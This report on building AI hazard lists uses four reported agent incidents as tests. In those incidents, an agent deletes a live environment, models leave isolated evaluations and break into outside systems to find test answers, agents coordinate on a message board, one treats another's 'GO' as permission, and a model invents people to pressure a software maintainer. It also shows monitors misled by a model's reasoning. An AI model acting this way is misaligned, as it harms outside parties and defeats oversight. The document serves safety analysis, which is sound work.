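Kiro is Amazon's AI coding agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, let it change a live system. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour outage.

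Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". The Stack quotes a spokesperson who called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon also says the interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers enquired about it. If Amazon is right about the scale, Gardhouse and Oueslati overstate it by describing a regional outage.

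The two accounts of the cause are compatible, since the Financial Times's sources explain who chose the deletion and Amazon explains why it was possible. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem with the same permissions. That is true, but a tester can't learn from it whether Kiro tends to delete an environment when a smaller change would do.

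Amazon also has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about permissions. Fortune (2026) reports that the first version of internal documents for a later meeting about outages listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a run of problems. Someone deleted the phrase before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its cause was unrelated to AI.

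After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This would help whichever account is right.

### OpenAI's models in Hugging Face's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The models were supposed to stay isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test, and obtained limited private data.

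Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion first. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell an autonomous agent was responsible but not which model the agent used. OpenAI identified its own models five days later.

OpenAI gives four patterns of misalignment as contributing causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised. Most of the agents already had the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

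One agent reasoned that it shouldn't attack an outside company and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part. Hammond and colleagues' category of collusion covers the agents' use of the message board, but mistaking another agent's message for permission is a more specific hazard and easier to test.

OpenAI's organisation also contributed. Monitors that read models' written reasoning covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the monitors' current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know about the board or its significance.

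### Claude in three organisations' systems

OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

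The three models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. It came to recognise that the company was real and continued.
- Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, concluded that it was real, and stopped.

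Anthropic at first considered this "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", but revised that diagnosis in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, and had tested whether Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was fake. Researchers restarted the model partway through the recorded run and made it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

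The company now identifies two forms of misalignment. One is recklessness, and the other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The research model's decision to stop looks less reassuring than it did in July, because the model usually kept attacking when researchers reran it.

In STPA's terms, the July account describes a controller that has a false belief about what it controls and acts reasonably on that belief. The September account suggests that the model's goal of finishing the task helped produce the belief. An analyst who accepted the July account would deal with the internet connection but not change the model. The connection still mattered, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment.

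### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

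In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The attempt was clearly a hazard, but whether it also counts as an incident depends on the definition. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that definitions differ on whether to include potential harm.

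No agent escaped from a sandbox in this case. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers (filters that block help with attacks) and hadn't told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat going beyond the exercise's scope as the only way to solve it. But agents misbehaved even in some runs with correct instructions.

Later experiments make it harder to blame the set-up alone. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, though Mythos 5 was the worst. AISI (2026) now treats both alignment failures and poor containment as contributing causes.

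According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a stunt to show off the developers' new models. That would be an odd explanation for AISI's report, in which a government body discloses its own mistakes.

### Three questions for five lists

For each list that came out before an event, an analyst can ask three questions:

1. Does the list have a category that fits the event?
2. Does that category treat the AI system as the one acting?
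3. Would the category have prompted a specific test or control relevant to the event?

AIR 2024 and NIST AI 600-1 date from mid-2024, Microsoft's original list from April 2025 and the EU Code from July 2025. OWASP's list came out in the same month as the Kiro outage, so the table leaves out that pair. For each list, the three events during evaluations share one row because the answers are nearly the same. The answers are this reference's reading, and another analyst could reasonably answer some differently.

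| Event | List | Fitting category? | System as actor? | Specific test or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | AIR 2024 | Weak: autonomous unsafe operation of systems | Partly | No |
| Kiro | NIST AI 600-1 | Weak: human-AI configuration | No | No, only a general warning about over-reliance |
| Kiro | Microsoft | Close: prioritization leading to user safety issues | Yes | Yes: a trial on a test copy where deletion is the quickest solution |
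| Kiro | EU Code | Weak: the outage was far too small to be a systemic risk | Yes | Partly: the appendix suggests reviewing tool access and oversight |
| Evaluations | AIR 2024 | Close on the harm: attacks on computer security | No, a person asks for the attack | No: the matching benchmark counts refusals |
| Evaluations | NIST AI 600-1 | Close on the harm: information security | No | Partly: ordinary security controls |
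| Evaluations | Microsoft | Close: insufficient isolation | Partly: the entry describes a missing barrier | Yes: a check of what the agent can reach |
| Evaluations | EU Code | Close: loss of control | Yes | Partly: open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour |
| Evaluations | OWASP | Close: rogue agents | Yes | Partly: a tester would have to split the category first |

The first question hardly separates the lists on the evaluation events, because every list has an entry that fits. The second separates them better, because AIR 2024 and NIST's list cover the harm but treat it as intended, while the Code and OWASP's list allow for an attack that no person intended. This result only partly favors lists derived from failure mechanisms, since the Code is a text about duties, although many of its entries resemble earlier alignment research.

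The third question is the hardest for all of them, and Anthropic's experience helps explain why. The company had already described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in reports on its models, and it says the incidents didn't involve a new kind of misalignment. But it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether the environment was real and no solution within the permitted scope, so the omission was a shortfall in testing rather than a coverage gap.

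Anthropic has since added such a test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time. A rate of 30% is still high for models that other people will run unsupervised, but Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts behaviour outside it.

### Controls that watch the wrong party

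A "cyberattack" category fits what happened to Hugging Face. But rules and usage policies on cyberattacks are mostly written for cases where a person uses a model to carry out the attack, so the controls based on them focus on that person. For example, a developer might check a customer's identity, refuse dangerous requests or close an account.

AISI could have the filters against malicious users switched off during the evaluations because it was a trusted tester. The testers had asked for an attack on a fictional target and were entitled to, so they had little reason to leave the filters on. The model needed watching, but nobody was using a monitor built for that purpose. AISI learned of the problem when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine.

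The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls what the agents did "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, which suggests a wish granted by means the wisher never wanted. A category with that name would identify the system as the source of the hazard without requiring proof of a hidden motive.

Some evidence counts against the simple version of this argument. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers from its Fable 5 model on the records and found that they would have blocked all three main incidents. A filter that examines actions can stop an attack regardless of who wanted it. OpenAI similarly found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could reduce their propensity to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

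So a control designed for human attackers may work well on a model. The assumption about who attacks causes problems earlier, when someone decides whether the control can be turned off. If malicious users are the only hazard on the list, testers have a good reason to turn off the filter when they trust the user. They have to keep it or find a substitute if the list also includes the possibility that the model may attack outsiders while doing an authorised task.

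A monitor can watch the right party and still miss an incident. Anthropic also tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated. An engineer who relied on the overnight agent's morning summary would have a similar problem. A useful entry would be "the agent's stated reasons mislead its monitor", and a tester could check for it by giving the monitor the actions without the reasons.

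For the organisation under attack, the older category works well. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew which model was responsible.

### Rules that apply whatever the cause

A defender of duty-derived lists can reply that a good rule against unauthorised access applies no matter who breaks in or why. GitHub, which hosts the software project in the AISI case, confirmed that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service. According to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. This was weeks before OpenAI published its explanation of the models' behaviour.

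An analyst could use such a rule to derive the entry "a test reaches systems that don't belong to it". This covers a misconfigured connection, a careless tester and a model that breaks out. It also leads directly to the control of checking every route to the internet before the test begins. Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. On the third question, a plain outcome-based entry therefore does better than most of the table's entries about AI.

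Some hacking laws are harder to turn into hazards because criminal offences often depend on what a person knew or intended. The analyst has to take only the outcome from the law and leave out the state of mind.

The reply also works less well for AISI, which wanted its agents to have internet access so they could download tools. Its staff needed a restriction that allowed downloads but stopped agents from deceiving strangers, and to write it they had to imagine that an agent might try such deception. AISI says it hadn't previously been clear that models trained to be aligned needed such instructions.

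A rule against unauthorised access does not cover the Kiro incident, because the engineer's role had the permission and the access therefore counted as authorised in the system. An analyst would need a rule about a different outcome, such as the loss of a live service.

Outcome-based entries also don't show when to expect trouble. In the evaluations, trouble often came when an agent couldn't find a legitimate solution. Someone who had studied reward hacking could test for this by giving the agent an impossible task and checking whether it stops and reports the problem. The retailer, for example, could ask its agent for a search speed that the database can't reach without losing records. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely.

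### Hindsight, broad categories and four cases

Microsoft's list of 27 failure modes includes a sample scenario in which an agent deletes database entries to free up storage, which resembles the later Kiro incident. But nobody in April 2025 knew which of the 27 would matter by December. An analyst can find the right entry much more easily after an incident than when planning a month of tests.

The order of publication matters for the same reason. Galdon Clavell and colleagues warn that an agent with deletion access may over-interpret an instruction. This warning is a good entry, but their paper came out seven months after the Kiro outage, so it can't count as a prediction.

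A fairer experiment would give a hazard list and a description of the system to people who didn't know about the incident, and ask them to write the tests they thought necessary. A second group, who knew what had happened, would judge whether any of those tests would have exposed the problem. No one appears to have done this with the four incidents. In related work, Kumar and colleagues use records of real incidents to find mechanisms that an automatically generated set of tests has missed.

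Broad categories make the first question too easy, because a category such as "rogue agents" could fit almost anything an agent does wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts public incidents from 2016 to 2026 by how the interaction between people and agents failed. It found that highly autonomous agents required no new failure mode. The paper acknowledges that this partly reflects its method, because most of the incidents used to create the categories involved less autonomous systems.

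Comparing incidents with a hazard list is more useful when some can be left unmatched. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 222 workplace AI incidents, 11 cases of agent failure and thousands of generated scenarios with an existing list. It marks anything without a suitable category as unmatched and uses those items to extend the list. The table above would be more informative if each "weak" entry had to be either a match or a miss, but the decision would depend even more on the reader.

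Even a narrow label can fit an incident poorly. IST maps the incidents to a loss-of-control framework that it published in February 2026, before most of them took place. It finds goal misgeneralisation in the OpenAI case because the model was "hyperfocused" on its challenge. But a model that pursues its assigned task too hard hasn't necessarily learned a different goal, and the evidence fits reward hacking at least as well.

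The four cases also overlap, so they provide less evidence than four independent cases would. Three involved cybersecurity exercises with safeguards reduced, and Mythos 5 took part in two of those. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly wrote, after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, that two in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". *agent-risk* (2026) shows that a larger comparison is possible. It used two language models from different families to code 23 taxonomies, surveys and governance frameworks alongside 30 agent incidents, to help choose which agent characteristics a risk assessment should cover.

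The published counts don't establish a general failure rate or how often a coding agent will delete a retailer's orders. Anthropic's first review found about one affected run in 23,500, and AISI found about one in 12. The rates differ mostly because Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet, while AISI counted runs of a single exercise that sometimes appeared to have no legitimate solution.

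The choice of incidents also favours lists written about agents, because all four concern agents that acted badly. A set of incidents about biased hiring or copied artwork would probably favour AIR 2024 and match very little in OWASP's list.

The two lists that did worst on the second question are also the two oldest, written when few companies let agents work unsupervised. The same methods might have produced different entries in 2026. But age can't be the whole explanation, because Shevlane and colleagues had proposed tests for deception and self-proliferation in 2023, a year before either list.

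## Using both derivations together

If a company has made both lists, it is better to compare them in a table, with failure mechanisms as rows and duties as columns, than to merge them and delete the duplicates. Merging would lose information. For example, "customer records are lost", which comes from a duty, would replace both "the copying tool counts attempts as successes" and "the agent deletes old orders to speed up the search", although these need different tests.

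### A matrix for the overnight agent

The analyst fills a cell only if the mechanism in that row could by itself lead to a breach of the duty in that column. The table below applies this rule to the retailer's coding agent. Article 14 of the AI Act probably doesn't bind the retailer, but it can still serve as a column.

| Failure mechanism | Company policy: do not delete customer records | GDPR: protect personal data from loss and exposure | AI Act, Art. 14: people can stop the system safely | Copyright: do not copy code without a licence |
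|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copying tool counts attempts as successes, so the agent deletes orders it never copied | Records deleted | Personal data lost | – | – |
| Training rewarded finished tasks, so the agent deletes old orders to speed up the search | Records deleted | Personal data lost | – | – |
| A file contains hidden instructions to export customer data, and the agent follows them | – | Personal data exposed | – | – |
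| A background program keeps running after the engineer stops the agent | – | – | The stop fails | – |
| The agent leaves a destructive command out of its morning summary | – | – | – | – |

The last row is empty because none of the four duties forbids a misleading summary. A tester who worked only from these duties would have no reason to check for one. The hazard stays on the list whether or not a duty is found to cover it. The analyst should first look for another law that might apply. California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because its clause on deception covers only deception of the model's developer. The retailer can also create the missing duty with a company rule that the summary must include every destructive command.

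The copyright column is empty because the causal model left out copied code, which runs as well as original code. The analyst can use this gap to go back to the system and ask how the agent could end up using someone else's code. It might reproduce code from its training data or paste in code from a public project. Each possibility becomes a new row, and a tester can compare the agent's changes with public code.

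The first two rows have identical cells. A list made only from duties would probably combine them into one entry, and a tester who fixed the copying tool might consider the problem solved.

A broad column heading such as "keep the system reliable" would spoil the matrix, because it would apply to every row and leave none empty. A filled cell means only that a rule forbids the result, not that anyone has the hazard under control.

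An analyst who needs more rows can take some from an existing catalogue. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue risk sources for general-purpose AI, with a section on agents. They wrote the descriptions to be neutral towards any regulatory framework, which suits a table whose columns already come from the law. They recommend using the catalogue as a checklist to reduce the chance of oversights, and warn that it isn't exhaustive.

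### Risks and mechanisms in the Eticas taxonomy

The matrix works only if the analyst has separated what goes wrong from how it goes wrong. The Eticas taxonomy does this with a field called "mechanisms" under each risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues give four mechanisms for the leakage of sensitive information:

- The model reveals personal data that someone entered while using it.
- The model reproduces personal data from its training.
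- One customer's data reaches another customer.
- Someone extracts the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives the model.

The firm has tests for revealed inputs and reproduced training data. The entry also lists the other two mechanisms and shows that they have no tests. If the list had only a single line for "leakage", the two working tests could make that entry look finished.

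Measuring the two kinds of leakage separately also lets the firm grade them differently, which a single leakage rate would not. A model gets the worst severity score if it reveals entered data in 60% of trials or training data in 30%. The firm reasons that people who type in personal data have some idea that they are exposing it, while people whose data was in the training set have none.

Unlike a matrix, the taxonomy links laws to the risk as a whole, so an auditor can't see which mechanisms a law covers. For example, it links the risk to the part of the AI Act's Article 15 on confidentiality attacks. That clause fits an attacker who extracts personal data much better than a fault that shows one customer another's orders. The firm also publishes the mechanisms only for its worked examples, so outsiders can't look for empty slots in most of the taxonomy.

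### Estimating what both lists missed

An empty slot or row is visible because somebody wrote down the mechanism. A hazard on neither list does not appear in the matrix, but capture–recapture, the fish-counting method, gives a rough estimate of how many such hazards there are. *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, traces the method to Petersen's 1896 estimate of fish migrating into Denmark's Limfjord and Lincoln's independent work on waterfowl in 1930.

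Suppose the retailer's duty-derived list has 40 hazards, its mechanism-derived list has 50, and 20 are on both. (These figures are invented.) The duty-derived list contains 20 of the other list's 50 hazards, or 40%. If that is typical, it contains 40% of all the hazards there are, so the total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. With n1 and n2 as the lengths of the lists and m as the number shared, the formula is:

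N ≈ n1 × n2 / m = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

| | On the mechanism-derived list | Not on it |
|---|---|---|
| On the duty-derived list | 20 | 20 |
| Not on it | 30 | 30 (estimated) |

The retailer has seen 70 hazards, so about 30 remain unseen. Chapman's 1951 correction adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which gives an estimated total of 98.6 here. The correction matters more when the overlap is small, and it still gives an estimate when the lists have no hazards in common and the simple formula would divide by zero.

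As with FMEA and STPA, the estimate is too low if the lists share blind spots and so aren't independent. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated pairs of inspectors looking for 30 defects in a piece of software. When both inspectors were good and every defect was easy to find, the median estimate from Chapman's version was exactly right. When 20 of the 30 defects were hard to find, the median estimate was about 14, which is 53% too low, because both inspectors had found mostly the same easy defects.

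A more recent experiment shows how confident a wrong estimate can look. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used the method to count AI agents' actions that were missing from every log. In the main test, the programs that carried two activity logs went down together and then restarted. With only those logs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs. The intervals were typically about four actions wide, but the estimates were on average 54 too low. Adding a record of the system's final state, which didn't depend on the same programs, raised the result to 269 of 277. (Theodoro had set aside another 23 runs for technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300.)

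By analogy, a hazard list derived from legal duties and one derived from a causal model should have fewer gaps in common than two lists that both draw on OWASP. But they can still miss the same hazards, especially if the two analysts ask the same language model for ideas.

If the two lists aim at different hazards, the estimated total is too high. Suppose 10 of the retailer's 40 duty-derived hazards concern copyright, discrimination and other matters that the causal model doesn't try to cover, and 15 of the 50 mechanism-derived hazards are outside the subjects of the chosen laws. Without these, the lists have 30 and 35 hazards and still share 20. The estimated total falls from 100 to about 53, of which the retailer has seen 45. That leaves about eight unseen within the common scope, compared with 30 before.

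The estimate depends heavily on the scope of the lists, so the analyst has to settle the scope before comparing them. Otherwise, the analyst could easily get the number they want by removing inconvenient entries. Once the scopes match, any remaining error probably makes the estimate too low, so it can serve as a rough minimum.

### The method on real hazard lists

Britain's Ministry of Defence tried the calculation when two companies were competing for the same equipment contract. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006) report in *Measuring Hazard Identification* that a safety auditor matched the companies' hazard lists halfway through, and a different auditor, who had not seen the earlier results, did so at the end.

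| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Shared | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

(The halfway figures leave out optional features that the ministry later dropped. With them, the estimate was about 84.)

On these numbers, the companies went from missing about 11 hazards to missing about one. Caseley and colleagues think the analyses had matured, which is plausible, but the second auditor may also have been more generous in matching entries. One company had written "human error" where the other had three entries, including inadequate training, and the result depends on whether that counts as one match or three.

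Matching the two lists would be even harder for the retailer, because one starts from outcomes and the other from mechanisms. The analyst first has to restate the entries in both as hazards. For example, three mechanisms that each leave order records missing should count as one hazard.

When two hazard lists overlap little, many hazards may be on neither. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, studied a British clinic for patients on blood thinners. They gave two matched groups of five staff the same diagram of the clinic's work. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and found 72 risks. The other used a quicker "what if" method and found 61. Fewer than half of each group's risks matched the other's. The estimated total from Chapman's formula was 190, which leaves about 80 risks on neither list.

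Potts and colleagues also checked the lists against earlier incident reviews, interviews and board meetings. Poor communication with family doctors was a key problem in those sources but was largely absent from both lists, because the diagram both groups used covered only work under the clinic's direct control. The FMEA group asked whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it didn't fit the method.

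An imperfect estimate can still help inspectors decide whether to search again. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of inspectors who find 20 of 30 defects when their company wants at least 57% found. If they estimate a total of 24 defects, they are 20% too low but still right to stop, because they have found 67%. With a target of 70%, the same estimate would lead them to stop too early.

### Which list to make first

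No study appears to have compared different orders of doing the two derivations on one AI system, so the following comparison is based on judgement. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

| Order | Cost | Legal defensibility | Risk of anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties first | Lowest at the start, since the analyst needs only documents | Strong for named duties, weaker for foreseeable failures that no rule names | High: the causal analysis can become a search for ways to break the listed rules |
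| Mechanisms first | Higher at the start, since the analyst needs access to the system | Good, if the analyst then reads the law line by line | Lower, though the analyst may only look for clauses that fit known hazards |
| In parallel | Highest, since it takes two people or teams | Strongest, because the records show two separate searches | Lowest, until the teams compare notes |

The estimate also means little unless the two lists are made in parallel, because an analyst who has seen the first list can't make an independent second one. This can take a lot of time. The two defence companies spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification. A small retailer could do much less, with one person reading the rules for a day while another draws the control structure.

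A retailer with only one analyst should probably start with failure mechanisms, because it is harder to think freely about how an agent might fail after a week of reading prohibitions. Reading a law line by line is fairly routine and can be done afterwards. A company facing a legal deadline has a good reason to start with duties instead, provided that it goes on to consider mechanisms.

### Open problems in identifying risks

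Making the lists in a sensible order leaves some difficulties unsolved. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists five unsolved problems in identifying the risks of the most advanced AI systems. The examples here apply these problems to the overnight agent.

| Open problem | On the overnight agent |
|---|---|
| Looking beyond a model's capabilities and tendencies to its permissions, its setting and the people who use it | A modest model with credentials for the live database can do more damage than a brilliant one without them |
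| Finding risks that arise from complex interactions, or that nobody yet knows about | A paused backup and a deletion are each harmless alone |
| Finding possible events that have no precedent | No incident report describes the failure |
| Judging how well controls work when few have a long record of use | Nobody knows how often the automated check misses a harmful command |
| Anticipating harms that appear only after others build on a model | The model's developer has never seen the retailer's database |

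Ziosi and colleagues find that many AI companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and tendencies, and address permissions and settings less systematically. The matrix helps fill this gap if the analyst includes permissions in the causal model. It doesn't show whether a control works, so each row should also record the control and its latest test.

They also repeat a warning from earlier research that a taxonomy can seem complete when it isn't. A filled matrix has the same problem. As a partial remedy, they advise recording a risk register's scope, its assumptions, the methods used to find the risks, and every later change. Someone who finds a missing hazard can then tell whether the analyst overlooked it or deliberately left it out.

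### Learning from incidents and experiments

After an incident, the analyst should check the rows and the columns separately. In the Hugging Face case, one agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission to attack. A rule against unauthorised access already covers the result, but a company with several agents may need a new row for the mistaken permission. The Kiro outage suggests a missing column for the duty to keep live services running.

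Public incident databases are a poor guide to how common a failure is. Ziosi and colleagues point out that many rely on voluntary reports, which may favour events that attract attention over those that are likely or severe. The retailer's own near misses, such as commands the automated check blocked, are more relevant to its agent.

The retailer can also check its list directly against incidents. Caseley and colleagues describe a measure by Suokas, who calculated what share of the hazards in accident reports an analysis had identified. For one established method, the share was 71%. The retailer could do the same each year with its near misses, using the version of the list that existed before they happened. Even a high score would not show whether the list covers hazards that haven't yet caused trouble.

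Analysts can use experiments to add rows before anyone is hurt. The sepsis study, for example, supports a row for agents that divide a job and leave the combined result untested. A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk doesn't mean the risk is low, because the outcome depends on the team's members, instructions and number of attempts, and on the tools the model can use. The analyst should therefore record a negative result with its date and conditions, and keep the row.

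Some findings will fall outside the scope of both lists. Potts and colleagues recommend writing these down and reviewing them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. As incidents and experiments add the same entries to both lists, the overlap grows and the lists stop being independent. To repeat the capture–recapture estimate, the retailer would need new lists from people who haven't seen the old ones.
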